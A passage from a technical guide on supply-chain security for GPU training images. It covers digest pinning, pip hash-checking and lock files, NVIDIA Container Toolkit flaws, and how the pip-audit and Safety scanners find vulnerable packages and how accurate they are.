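jvt.me's *Checking the digest for a Docker image, using crane* (2025) recommends the second form. Docker then pulls by digest and ignores the tag, which stays in the line for the benefit of people and update tools. Docker doesn't check that the two agree, so a careless edit can leave "26.02" next to the digest of an older release.

Many Dockerfiles have more than one `FROM` line because they compile software in one image and copy the result into a smaller one. Chainguard, a company that sells hardened images, demonstrates a case where the final image was pinned to a digest several months old while the build image followed a moving tag. The build succeeded, but the program failed when it ran because the Python version in the build image had changed. Pinning both to digests of compatible images prevents this.

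The lines after `FROM` are a bigger gap:

```dockerfile
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y git
RUN pip install datasets peft
```

Both commands fetch whatever is current on the day of the build. The first uses apt, the package installer of Debian and Ubuntu Linux. *SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) explains that Debian's stable releases freeze package versions but still receive security updates and critical bug fixes. Two builds from the same Dockerfile a month apart can therefore contain different system files.

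A team can point apt at a dated snapshot of the archive or at a frozen mirror. It is simpler to install the system packages once in the team's own base image and reference that image by digest in the project's Dockerfile. The team then has to rebuild the base image regularly to pick up fixes from Debian and Ubuntu.

The finished image has its own digest however it was built, and the launch configuration should use that digest. Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, contrasts a configuration that requests `nginx:1.13.9` with a command that gives the digest instead. With the digest in its launch configuration, the example team gets the same image on all eight nodes, including the replacement added on day six, even if nobody could repeat the build.

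### Hash-checked installs and lock files

For Python packages, pip's hash-checking mode does the job that the digest does for a base image. Each entry in the requirements file has an exact version and the hash of the file that pip may install:

```text
attrs==25.1.0 \
    --hash=sha256:c75a69e28a550a7e93789579c22aa26b0f5b83b75dc4e08fe092980051e1090a
```

A single hash in a requirements file turns on pip's hash-checking mode for the whole installation. Every package, including transitive dependencies, must then have an exact version and a hash, or pip stops with an error. According to pip's documentation, an attacker could otherwise slip in malicious code through any package without a hash. An entry can list several hashes, which is necessary when a package has different wheels for different platforms.

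PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), from the group that maintains pip, says that version 26.2 added the option `--no-require-hashes`, which stops pip from turning on hash-checking mode automatically. pip then checks only the packages that have hashes. The option is for people who combine hashed packages with local folders or code repositories, for which pip has no hash to check. A reviewer should look for it in build files, since it lets packages without hashes install without causing an error.

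*Use “pip install” safely* recommends a stricter command:

```bash
python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps \
    --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

With `--require-hashes`, the installation fails even if somebody has deleted every hash from the file. `--no-deps` prevents pip from adding packages that the file doesn't list. `--only-binary :all:` stops pip from using source distributions, but some GPU packages come only as source code. The team has to compile those itself, on a machine without customer data, and list the hashes of the resulting wheels.

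Such a file would be tedious to write by hand. In *What's new in pip 26.1*, Willison (2026) locked two packages with all their dependencies, which produced a 519-line file. Tools such as uv and pip-compile generate lock files automatically, but for years each tool used its own format. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed a common format called `pylock.toml`, which Python's developers accepted in March 2025.

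The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* requires at least one hash for every wheel, source distribution or other archive, and an exact commit ID for code from a repository. The installer picks a file from the list, downloads it and checks its hash. It must not choose a different wheel based on what a server currently offers. A local folder gets no hash, though, and a company's own training code often enters the image from such a folder, so the team should record that code's commit separately.

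Support for `pylock.toml` is still uneven. When pip 26.1 began to install from these files, Stéphane warned in *Announcement* that the feature was experimental and might change a lot or disappear. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install from a pylock.toml lockfile with pip* says that without `--no-deps`, pip can still install packages that aren't in the lock file. *Help me shake out pip-lock* describes several independent implementations at different stages of maturity. A team that needs something dependable now is probably better off with a hashed requirements file, which pip has supported since version 8.0.

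The example team should also run the locking tool inside its pinned base image. According to Arch Linux's manual page *pip lock*, the result is guaranteed only for the current Python version and platform, so a lock file made on a Mac may list wheels that a Linux GPU node can't use. The base image already contains NVIDIA's own build of PyTorch, so the team should leave PyTorch out of the list. Otherwise pip may replace NVIDIA's build with the one from PyPI.

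Many projects use saved `pip freeze` output as a lock file. It lists the name and version of each installed package but not the hashes, which PyPI's security staff say a lock file needs to be secure and reproducible. The omission is easy to miss because PyPI doesn't let published files change and the same version usually gives the same file. But an internal mirror or a second package server could offer a different file under the same version number, and pip would have no local hash to check it against. PyTorch users often download from two servers, which makes such a mix-up more likely.

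### Same bytes, repeatable builds, origin and flaws

A digest or a file hash establishes only the first property in this table.

| Property | Meaning | How a team gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Same bytes | The image is identical to the one the team recorded | Digest |
| Reproducible build | Building again from the same source gives the same bytes | Fixed inputs, and a build process without timestamps or other variation |
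| Known origin | A particular person or build system produced the image | Signature and build provenance |
| Absence of flaws | The software has no vulnerabilities or malicious code | No method proves this; scanning and review find some of them |

Pinning makes a build only partly reproducible. Two builds of the same fully pinned Dockerfile normally have different digests, because the layers record when each file changed. A reproducible build removes such differences, so a second party can build the image independently and compare the results. This comparison can expose a compromised build machine, which a digest alone can't do, because a tampered image also has a stable digest. The example team can't reproduce its base image, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of many CUDA libraries. Running the same image twice can also produce different models, because GPUs may add numbers in a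 different order each time.

To establish origin, the publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced the image with that digest. Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024) describes how registries store signatures and provenance statements. Each is a separate object with a "subject" field that contains the image's digest, so adding a signature doesn't change the image. A tool can query the registry for every object that refers to a given digest. API Evangelist's *OCI Distribution Specification* lists signatures, provenance statements and SBOMs (machine-readable lists of an image's components) among the results. When the team copies an image into its private registry, it has to copy these objects too.

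PyPI has a similar system called attestations. The sample `pylock.toml` file in the specification records that the attrs package came from the repository `python-attrs/attrs` through a particular publishing workflow. PyPI's staff write that attestations help users notice a release that didn't come through the project's usual process. The specification's installation steps don't include checking them, so a reviewer has to compare the old and new lock files when a version changes. If a package has lost its attestation, the reviewer should find out why before approving the update.

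A valid signature shows which key or account signed the image, but not whether the owner of that key or account did the signing. An attacker who takes over a project's build system can publish malware with a genuine signature and accurate provenance. The signature check also has to specify which signers to accept, because otherwise it would accept an image that an attacker signed with their own key or account.

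An image pinned by digest keeps any flaws it contains. Lock files have the same limit. If a team creates one while a malicious release is on PyPI, pip will install the malicious file because its hash matches the one in the lock file.

### Making the pin stick

People in a hurry will break a rule that everyone should use digests, so it helps to enforce it automatically. Some registries, including Amazon's, have a setting that rejects an upload to a tag already in use. This protects the team's own images from accidental replacement and from an attacker who has stolen an upload login. It has no effect on other people's registries, and anyone with administrator rights can turn it off.

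Kubernetes can also reject unpinned images before they start. An admission rule is a test that the cluster applies to each new pod, and this expression fails any pod with an image that lacks a digest:

```text
object.spec.containers.all(c, c.image.contains('@sha256:'))
```

Pods can also have setup containers, which need the same test. The expression checks only the format of the image's name, so it would accept a malicious image pinned by digest. A stricter rule also requires the image to come from the company's registry and to be signed by the company's build system.

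Other admission rules look up the tag and replace it with the current digest, so researchers don't have to copy long strings. Such a rule should be applied to the job's template, not to each pod. Otherwise the cluster looks up the tag again when it replaces a failed node, and the replacement may get a different image.

A running container's files can also stop matching the pinned image. The container normally gets a writable layer on top of the image, where a startup script can install packages or malicious code can alter a library without changing the image's digest. On Kubernetes, setting `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` prevents writes to this layer, so the job needs separate writable folders for temporary files and checkpoints.

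The temporary folder remains a weak spot in training jobs. PyTorch can compile parts of a model during the run, and it saves the compiled code to a cache folder before loading it. If the team blocks programs from running from that folder, compilation fails. A read-only file system protects the installed software, but an attacker can still run new code from the cache or directly in memory. Each job should at least start with an empty cache, so that nothing left by one job can affect the next.

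### GPU libraries from the host

An image for GPU training is incomplete until its container starts, because the driver stays on the host. NVIDIA's driver includes libraries that the training process loads, as well as a part that runs inside the host's operating system. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host, adds these libraries to each container as it starts. It also updates the container's list of available libraries, and Wiz's *CVE-2025-23267* traces one of the flaws below to this step.

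Two nodes can run the same image digest with different driver libraries, and those libraries have full access to the conversations and the weights. The team should also pin the machine image it uses to start its nodes. The launch script can log the driver and toolkit versions on each node and abort the launch if they differ across the eight nodes.

The toolkit needs particular attention because it has extensive rights on the host and handles images that may come from strangers. It has had several serious flaws since 2024:

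| Flaw | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the 2024 flaw could give a specially made image access to the host's files when the toolkit was in its default configuration. RedGem's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) mentions CVE-2025-23359, a later flaw of the same kind. The most severe of the 2025 flaws, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 out of 10 and let an attacker run code with elevated rights. The security company Wiz named it NVIDIAScape. EGI's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), an advisory for European research computing centres, gave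 sites one week to patch, apply a workaround or remove the software.

Many clusters install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which has its own version numbers. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists 25.3.1 as the version that fixes the two July 2025 flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists every version up to and including 26.3.1 as affected by the 2026 flaw.

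Isolating the network doesn't remove this risk. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* points out that the host doesn't have to be reachable from outside, because the attack can arrive in an image. Pinning helps somewhat, since an attacker can't replace a pinned image with a malicious one. On a shared cluster, though, another team may run an image from any source, and an escape from that container puts everyone's data on the host at risk. Companies that rent GPU machines should ask the provider which toolkit version it runs, because they may not be able to check or update it themselves.

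### Patches and deleted images

A pinned image receives no patches until somebody rebuilds it. This matters little during the nine-day run, because the team wouldn't change the software halfway through anyway. But missing patches accumulate between runs. If nobody edits the Dockerfile for eight months, the next job starts with eight-month-old system libraries. Whether pinning lowers the overall risk therefore depends on how quickly the team updates the image.

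Teams usually automate updates to pinned digests. Renovate and Dependabot look up the digest that a tag currently points to and open a pull request to replace the old digest in the Dockerfile. The blogger at jvt.me relies on Renovate for this. The team's tests then build the new image and run a short training job, and a person approves the change.

Approving an update to a pinned image can easily become a formality, because the reviewer sees only one 64-digit string replacing another. The request is much easier to judge if the build also lists the packages that changed. Some teams approve these requests automatically once the tests pass. This keeps the software current, but a malicious image that passes the tests is accepted, as it would be with a moving tag.

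Janetakis, a developer who writes about Docker, pins images in production but not in his example projects, where he wants to find out quickly when an update breaks something. He found that the security scanner Snyk silently failed on images specified by digest, though he says this may have changed since. A team can test for this by scanning a pinned image with a known vulnerability and checking whether the scanner reports it.

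A digest also doesn't guarantee that the image will stay available. Registries can delete images, and many have clean-up rules that remove any image without a tag. When a publisher moves a tag to a new image, the old one may lose its only tag, so these rules are likely to delete images that other people have pinned. Pulling a deleted image fails with an error, which is safer than receiving different contents but could still leave the example job without a replacement node on day six.

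The team should keep its own copy of every image it pins, give the copy a tag that nobody moves, and exempt it from clean-up for as long as anyone may need to rerun or investigate the training job. It should also keep copies of the files listed in the lock file for that long, because a hash can't be used to recover a package that its author has deleted from PyPI. If the team later has to remove a bad image, it must delete the image itself as well as the tag. *How Container Registries Work*, from iximiuz Labs, notes that untagging an image doesn't remove it, so any job that specifies the image's digest can still start it.

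## How pip-audit and Safety find vulnerable packages

The team needs a dependency scanner to learn which packages in a pinned image have since turned out to be vulnerable. The scanner lists the packages in an environment and looks up each name and version in a database of advisories. It finds only published flaws because it doesn't examine the packages' code.

pip-audit is a free scanner from pip's maintainers, the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA). According to PyPA's *pip-audit*, the tool's documentation, the security company Trail of Bits helps maintain it with support from Google. Safety is a commercial scanner with a limited free plan, made by a company of the same name that used to be called PyUp.

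### From a package list to an exit code

Both tools go through roughly the same six steps:

1. List the packages. The scanner collects names and versions from an installed environment, a requirements file or a lock file.
2. Resolve missing dependencies. An installed environment already includes every transitive dependency, and so does a complete lock file. A requirements file that names only a dozen packages does not, so the scanner has to work out what else pip would install.
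3. Normalise the names. Python's packaging rules treat `Typing_Extensions`, `typing.extensions` and `typing-extensions` as the same package. The scanner converts each name to lower case and replaces any run of dots, hyphens and underscores with one hyphen.
4. Look up the advisories for each name.
5. Compare the installed version with the versions that each advisory covers.
6. Report the matches and return an exit code, the number that a program passes back when it finishes. Build systems usually treat 0 as success and stop at anything else.

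Docs.rs' *Crate uv_audit* describes a newer scanner that uses the same method, looking up a package's normalised name and standard version number in OSV. The scanner can also report when maintainers have archived or deprecated a project, which warns users that future flaws may not be fixed.

Suppose an older project at the example company still uses PyTorch 2.5.1 from PyPI, where the package's name is `torch`. A scanner that uses OSV sends this query:

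```json
{ "package": { "name": "torch", "ecosystem": "PyPI" }, "version": "2.5.1" }
```

The reply includes PYSEC-2025-41, the flaw that let a crafted file run commands in PyTorch's weights-only mode. These lines from OSV's record determine the match:

```json
"aliases": ["BIT-pytorch-2025-32434", "CVE-2025-32434",
            "GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6"],
"ranges": [{ "type": "ECOSYSTEM",
  "events": [{ "introduced": "0" }, { "fixed": "2.6.0" }] }]
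```

"Introduced: 0" means the range starts with the first published version, and it ends just before 2.6.0. PEP 440, Python's standard for version numbers, determines which versions fall in between.

| Installed version | Affected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1 | Yes | It comes before 2.6.0 |
| 2.6.0 | No | The range stops just short of it |
| 2.10.0 | No | 10 is greater than 6, although an alphabetical sort would put 2.10.0 first |
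| 2.6.0a0 | Yes | A test build counts as earlier than the finished version |

The last row applies to the example team because NVIDIA's image contains an early build of PyTorch 2.11. If an advisory gives 2.11.0 as the fixed version, the early build counts as vulnerable under these rules, even if NVIDIA has already included the fix.

The aliases are other databases' names for the same flaw. CVE numbers come from the international catalogue of vulnerabilities and GHSA numbers from GitHub. pip-audit merges records that share an alias, so the flaw appears once in its report:

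```text
Name  Version ID            Fix Versions
torch 2.5.1   PYSEC-2025-41 2.6.0
```

pip-audit then returns exit code 1. The fix column applies only to this flaw, so the team should scan again after upgrading, in case version 2.6.0 has flaws of its own.

OSV's record also includes a severity rating, which works out at 9.8 out of 10, but pip-audit doesn't print it. A request for severity scores was on PyPA's *Issues* list in mid-2024, and the documentation for the June 2026 version still has no option to fail only on severe flaws. By default, a minor flaw in a plotting library stops the build just as this one does.

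### Where the advisories come from

The PyPA Advisory Database is a public collection of advisories, each stored in its own file and given an ID that starts with PYSEC. OSV combines these advisories with others from GitHub and elsewhere in a common format. PyPI also includes advisories in the metadata it publishes for each release, and pip-audit uses this metadata by default.

The *pypi.py* documentation for ppklib, a small Python library, includes an example in which PyPI's reply for NumPy 1.20.0 contains GitHub IDs and gives OSV as their source. Each entry lists the flaw's aliases, the versions that fix it and whether the publisher has withdrawn the advisory. Since the entries in this example come from OSV, switching pip-audit from PyPI to OSV may change its results less than one might expect from the names, at least for packages that are on PyPI. The choice matters much more for versions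 that PyPI doesn't have.

Safety's paid plans use the company's own database. Safety says it monitors more than 600,000 Python packages for signs of vulnerabilities by automatically analyzing code changes and discussions, and that its staff verify each entry. The database includes flaws that never received a CVE number, such as one that a developer mentions fixing in a changelog but doesn't report to a public database.

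### Running pip-audit

pip-audit accepts four kinds of input:

```bash
pip-audit                        # the installed environment
pip-audit -r requirements.txt    # a requirements file
pip-audit .                      # a project's pyproject.toml file
pip-audit --locked .             # the project's pylock.*.toml files
```

pip-audit can't directly read the lock file of pipenv, another package manager, but pipenv can convert the file to a requirements list. The plain `pip-audit` command is the easiest to misuse because it may scan the wrong packages if an engineer has installed pip-audit globally and then activates the training project's environment. pip-audit's changelog mentions a warning for this situation. Specifying the folder to scan with the `--path` option avoids the problem.

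The `-s osv` option switches pip-audit's database to OSV. In December 2025, pip-audit added support for Ecosyste.ms, another public source of advisories, and an `--osv-url` option for organisations that run their own copy of OSV (NewReleases, *pypi pip-audit 2.10.0*).

By default, pip-audit skips any package it can't check. It lists the skipped packages in its output, but a build system that checks only the exit code won't detect them. Exit code 0 means that pip-audit found no known vulnerabilities in the packages it could check. With `--strict`, the audit fails if pip-audit can't resolve or check even one package. A training pipeline should use this option, though the team will first have to deal with packages that pip-audit always skips.

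`--require-hashes` makes pip-audit follow the rules of pip's hash-checking mode. As in pip, a single hash in the requirements file also turns this mode on. If PyPI is the vulnerability source, pip-audit also compares the hashes with those PyPI has recorded, but if the source is OSV, it warns that only PyPI can fully verify them. A team that compiles some of its own wheels should test how pip-audit handles them, because PyPI has no record of their hashes.

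pip-audit's `--fix` option upgrades vulnerable packages to the first safe version. In an example from PyPA's documentation, version 0.5 of the web framework Flask has two flaws, one fixed in 0.12.3 and the other in 1.0, so pip-audit installs 1.0. If the vulnerable package is a transitive dependency, pip-audit pins it by adding a line to the requirements file.

Automatic fixes are risky in a training environment because a new library version can change how a model trains without causing an error. An automatic upgrade could also replace NVIDIA's PyTorch build with the one from PyPI. `pip-audit --fix --dry-run` shows the proposed upgrades without installing them, and the team can then run its usual tests on the ones it wants.

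pip-audit has no option to suppress exit code 1. A team that wants to continue anyway has to write something like `pip-audit || true` in its build script, where a reviewer can see it. A better choice for a single irrelevant advisory is `--ignore-vuln` with the advisory's ID, because other findings still stop the build. These exceptions don't expire, so somebody has to review them from time to time.

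### How an audit can run a package's code

PyPA warns against using `pip-audit -r` to check a stranger's requirements file before installing anything from it: "If you wouldn't `pip install` it, you should not `pip audit` it." PyPA describes the two commands as functionally equivalent.

The danger comes from resolving dependencies. If a package is available only as a source distribution, pip may have to run its build program just to find out which other packages it needs. pip-audit does this in a temporary environment to avoid conflicts with the user's other packages, but the build program still runs with the user's permissions and can read the user's files.

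Suppose a researcher at the example company finds a fine-tuning project online and audits its requirements file on the build machine. During the audit, a malicious package could read the registry login and the token for the company's source code. The package may have no advisory, so the audit could finish with exit code 0 even though the credentials have been stolen.

With a fully pinned and hashed file, pip-audit doesn't need pip at all:

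```bash
pip-audit --strict --require-hashes --disable-pip -r requirements.txt
```

This command reads the names and versions from the lock file and looks them up, without resolving or building any packages. It is also faster, since resolving dependencies can take about as long as installing them. However, the tool that created the lock file may have run the same build programs, so the safest place to create one is a disposable machine with no credentials.

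Scanning an environment after installation is too late to stop a malicious build program from running, but it avoids a second round of dependency resolution and examines the packages pip actually installed. Hopper (2026) reports that PyPI keeps two copies of a wheel's metadata, one from the upload form and one from inside the wheel, and doesn't check that they agree. A wheel's dependency list in PyPI's public data could therefore differ from the packages pip installs with it.

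### Running Safety

A developer installs Safety with pip and runs `safety scan` in a project folder to search it for requirements files and Python environments. In the sample output on Safety's website, one scan covers 1,236 dependencies, finds a flaw in version 3.1.4 of the template library Jinja2, and recommends upgrading to 3.1.5. The summary also mentions three more vulnerabilities that the scanner ignored under the company's policy. Anyone reviewing a Safety report should check for ignored vulnerabilities.

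The scan requires an account, and Safety prompts users who aren't logged in to register or log in before it continues. In an automated build, nobody is there to respond, so the build needs a stored key, which adds another secret to the build machine. The command `safety scan --apply-fixes` updates vulnerable packages, with the same risks as pip-audit's automatic fixes.

Safety's *Exit Codes* lists 0 for a clean scan and a non-zero code for vulnerabilities or other problems. Unlike pip-audit, Safety lets a team suppress the failure in a policy file, so a build can pass with known vulnerabilities even though the build script appears to enforce the scan. The team should require a review for changes to that file, as it does for changes to the Dockerfile.

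Safety's code has the permissive MIT licence, but its vulnerability data doesn't. Safety says its free plan is for one developer working on non-commercial projects and uses open-source vulnerability data. The paid plans use the full database and, according to Safety's documentation, start at $25 per user per month. New users get a seven-day trial of the Team plan before moving to the free one. The example company is building a commercial model, so it would need a paid plan.

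PyUp's *A curated database of insecure Python packages* put the older free database under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. PyUp later wrote that many teams had used it in commercial projects anyway, and that it had never taken legal action over this.

The free data can also be out of date. According to an older Safety changelog, the free database was updated once a month. At that rate, a flaw published the day after an update would go unnoticed for about three nine-day training runs. The monthly interval may no longer apply, because the company now says that the free plan uses open-source data. Safety claims to add most new vulnerabilities to its paid database within minutes of detection and to finish manual checks within hours.

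### The claim of four times more issues

Safety advertises that its database detects four times more security issues than public sources. In its PyPI documentation, Safety claims three times more "tracked vulnerabilities and malicious packages" than its free plan and other providers. It cites no independent test for either number, and none seems to support them.

Some advertised figures also count malicious packages together with accidental flaws, and a database can get much larger by listing thousands of fake packages that no training team would install. One incident can have several entries. Safety published two for the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, which public databases also covered. *Malicious code in litellm* (2026) includes text from Google's open-source security team, and *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) refers to the PyPA advisory.

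A tool with a bigger database may find flaws that pip-audit misses, particularly ones without a CVE number. The example team could use the seven-day trial to scan the same training image with both tools and check every difference. Twenty extra findings in packages the job uses would justify the price, unless most of them were false alarms.

### The two tools compared

| | pip-audit | Safety, free plan | Safety, paid plans |
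|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | PyPI by default; OSV or Ecosyste.ms as options | Open-source vulnerability data | Safety's own database |
| Cost | Free, including for companies | Free for one developer on non-commercial projects | From $25 per user per month |
| Offline use | No offline mode, but works with an internal copy of OSV | Requires an account | Available, according to Safety |
| Malicious releases | Reports those with a public advisory | Limited to what the open-source data includes | Reports those in Safety's database |
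| Lock files | `pylock.*.toml` and hashed requirements files | Requirements files; the documentation on PyPI names no other formats | Same as the free plan |

Offline use matters because an isolated build machine can't reach PyPI or OSV. In 2023, riwoodward's *Support for offline operation* asked pip-audit's maintainers to let the tool read a local copy of the PyPA database. The maintainers were reluctant, partly because they didn't want to rely on a file format that could change. One also argued that checking a fixed list of packages against a fixed copy of the database always gives the same result, so a team might as well run the check while it is online to download the database. Another user replied that banks deliberately keep their build machines offline and will accept a week-old database in return for a very narrow connection to the outside.

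The `--osv-url` option now meets much of that need, although the team must run its own OSV server. OSV-Scanner, a separate tool from Google, is a simpler alternative. According to its *Offline Mode* documentation, it can download the database on a connected machine and later scan without network access. Safety says its self-hosted and command-line tools also work offline.

The example team could also follow the maintainers' advice and scan its lock file on a connected machine, because the file contains no customer data. It should first remove the names of private packages, since an online lookup sends each name to an outside service.

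### What the scanners miss

These scans miss unpublished flaws, which is their most obvious gap. The advisory for PyTorch's weights-only flaw came out on 18 April 2025, so a scan of PyTorch 2.5.1 at the start of that month could not have reported it, although a crafted checkpoint would already have worked against the fine-tuning job. Daily scans only shorten the delay after an advisory appears.

Compiled libraries bundled in Python packages are hard to identify because they have their own versions. Suppose the team adds a package that reads compressed conversation archives, and its wheel contains a C decompression library. An advisory for a flaw in that library will probably cover the library but not every Python package that includes it. PyPA warns that pip-audit is unlikely to report such a flaw. The package's maintainers sometimes publish their own advisory, but the team can't count on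 it.

A Python scanner can detect the CUDA libraries in some installations but not others. DepScope, an index of package data, lists NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit as a separate dependency of PyPI's `torch` package, so a scanner can find its name and version. But the scanner reports a flaw only if somebody has published an advisory under that package's name. In NVIDIA's container image, the CUDA libraries are ordinary system files, which a Python scanner doesn't list, so the team has to follow NVIDIA's security bulletins or use a scanner that examines the whole image.

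Python scanners also miss system packages. The example Dockerfile installs git with apt, and pip-audit won't report a flaw in git, however old the installed version is. Conda, a package manager that many researchers use, installs both Python packages and system libraries. A Python scanner can usually identify Conda's copy of NumPy from its metadata, but it won't detect the encryption library that Conda installed alongside it.

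Copied code has no package name. If a researcher pastes a faster data loader from another project into the company's training repository, and that project later publishes a security fix, the scanner can't connect the fix with the copy. Installing the project from its repository leaves a name, but often a version that was never on PyPI. According to its changelog, pip-audit skips entries that point to a URL when it runs without dependency resolution. The team should record the source and commit of copied code so that somebody can check it by hand.

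If the example company publishes a private `chat-cleaner` package on an internal server, PyPI has no advisories for it, and pip-audit skips it. If a stranger has published an unrelated `chat-cleaner` on PyPI with the same version number, pip-audit may report that package's flaws instead. The `--index-url` option doesn't prevent this because it changes where pip-audit finds packages, not where it looks up advisories. If the internal server needs a password, pip-audit can't prompt for one and has to get it from a credential store.

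### PyTorch builds from PyTorch's own server

PyTorch often adds a suffix to the version number of builds on its own server, such as `+cu124` for CUDA 12.4 or `+cpu` for machines without a GPU. PEP 440 calls this a local version. *Let's permit `+local.version.label` in version specifiers* quotes the standard's rule that PyPI must not accept local versions.

cornelius-braun's *Failure to find dependency that was installed from extra index url*, a bug report of April 2023, shows the effect on pip-audit. The user had taken `torch` from an additional package server, and pip-audit 2.5.4 skipped it with the message that it wasn't on PyPI. The maintainers confirmed that this was how the tool worked. One explained that PyPI can't supply advisories for releases it doesn't have, "no matter how similar the version numbers look". Another user later reported the same failure with the CPU versions of `torch`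 and `torchvision`.

The discussion doesn't mention `+cu124` specifically. Since PyPI can't host a version with that suffix, the default lookup should fail in the same way. The report was still open in mid-2024, and later versions may behave differently. A team can check by running pip-audit with `--strict` on its environment and seeing whether it fails on `torch`.

The maintainers considered removing the suffix and looking up the ordinary version. One favoured this, perhaps as an option that users would have to turn on. The difficulty is that PEP 440 intends local versions for modified builds, which may contain extra bug fixes. A lookup without the suffix could therefore report a flaw that the build no longer has, or miss one that only the modified build contains. For PyTorch's own GPU builds, a false alarm seems much better than skipping the most important package in the environment. The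 team can do the lookup itself by putting the ordinary version in a separate file:

```bash
echo "torch==2.5.1" > torch-base.txt
pip-audit --no-deps -r torch-base.txt
```

This is harder with NVIDIA's image, because its early build of PyTorch 2.11 has no exact counterpart on PyPI. The team can check the nearest ordinary releases and read NVIDIA's release notes to see which fixes the build includes.

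### Advisories that arrive after the malware

Public databases often add an advisory for a malicious release once somebody notices it. PyPA published one for LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole credentials, at 16:15 UTC on 24 March 2026, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). GitHub published its advisory about 22 hours later, according to GCVE's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026). CIRCL's *MAL-2026-2144* reproduces a third record, from a project that runs new packages and watches for suspicious commands.

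If the example team had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 shortly before the first advisory, its scan that day would have found nothing wrong, but a scan of the same image two days later could have revealed the problem. The team can run the later scan only if it has kept the image or its lock file. If it has rebuilt the image with a newer LiteLLM, a scan of the new image won't show that the old one contained malware.

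pip-audit's default lookup relies on PyPI having a record of the exact version, but PyPI normally deletes malicious releases. After a deletion, pip-audit will probably skip the package, as it does with PyTorch's local versions. A search through old lock files should therefore query the OSV database with `-s osv` and also use `--strict`.

Advisories for malware and for accidental flaws look almost identical in a scan report. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), issued in July, describes an accidental flaw that let any logged-in user change a LiteLLM server's configuration. Upgrading usually fixes that kind of flaw. After the March malware, upgrading was not enough, because the code could already have sent out credentials and installed a background service that kept running without LiteLLM. PyPA advised affected users to replace all exposed credentials, isolate the environment and check it for unexpected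 changes. pip-audit exits with code 1 for either advisory, so somebody has to read the advisory before treating the finding as a routine upgrade.

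## How accurate scanners are in tests

Because of how it works, dependency scanning misses some flaws, such as those nobody has published yet. Researchers measure how often scanners are wrong in practice by running them on real software and checking the results. For Python projects, their estimates of the share of alerts that are false range from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. Much of this variation arises because the teams defined a correct finding differently.

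### Precision, recall and Jaccard similarity

Suppose the example team's image contains 10 vulnerabilities. Scanner A reports 12 findings, of which 8 are real and 4 are false alarms (false positives). It misses the other 2 vulnerabilities (false negatives). Scanner B reports 10 findings, 6 of which A also reports.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of A: the share of its findings that are real | 8 / 12 | 67% |
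| Recall of A: the share of real vulnerabilities that it finds | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Jaccard similarity of A and B: findings on both lists, divided by findings on either | 6 / (12 + 10 − 6) | 38% |

Calculating Jaccard similarity doesn't require knowing which findings are real, so two scanners that use the same faulty database could score 100% and both be wrong. The score also falls when one list is much shorter than the other, even if the longer list includes everything on the shorter one. If B reported only 3 of A's 12 findings and nothing else, the similarity would be 3/12, or 25%.

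### What counts as a correct finding

Measuring a scanner's precision and recall requires a reference list of real vulnerabilities. Some researchers count a finding as correct if an advisory lists the installed version as affected. Others also require the flaw to be reachable, meaning that a chain of function calls leads from the program to the flawed code.

The example company's older project uses PyTorch 2.5.1, which an advisory lists as having the flaw in weights-only loading, so the finding is correct under the version rule. But if the project loads only safetensors files, it never calls the flawed function, and the same finding is a false alarm under the reachability rule.

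The version rule tests whether a scanner matches names and versions correctly, while the reachability rule tests how many of its alerts are worth investigating. The same scan can have a precision near 100% under the version rule and 10% under the reachability rule.

### Errors in the package list

Many scanners work from an SBOM, so mistakes in that list of components cause mistakes in the results. Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues measured this effect on 1,000 PyPI packages in *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024). They installed each package with its required and optional dependencies, listed the contents of the environment with `pip freeze`, and passed the list to pip-audit. They used pip-audit's report as their reference list of vulnerabilities.

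They then ran five SBOM generators on each package's source code and gave the results to Grype, a free scanner. They also wrote their own generator as an extension of pip.

| SBOM generator | How it finds dependencies | Average precision | Average recall | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | Installs them in a test environment | 17% | 21% | 978 | 5 |
| ORT | Queries PyPI | 16% | 20% | 449 | 10 |
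| Syft | Reads project files | 12% | 16% | 926 | 21 |
| Trivy | Reads project files | 12% | 14% | 893 | 21 |
| GitHub | Uses its own dependency graph | 6% | 8% | 2,793 | 29 |
| Pip extension | Uses pip's own resolver | 81% | 80% | 47 | 3 |

Grype looks up only the packages named in the SBOM it receives, so it can miss a vulnerability in a dependency that the SBOM omits. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026) gives an example from gym, OpenAI's reinforcement learning library. Gym's requirements file names 15 packages, but Syft and Trivy listed only the 5 that had exact versions. After the researchers generated a lock file, both tools listed 32 packages, including the transitive dependencies. A scan of the shorter list would have skipped 27 of them.

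In Benedetti and colleagues' test, however, the opposite error, listing dependencies that pip never installed, was far more common. On average, these made up 75% of the dependencies in the SBOMs. The generators had picked them up from other files in the source code, and Grype then reported their flaws too.

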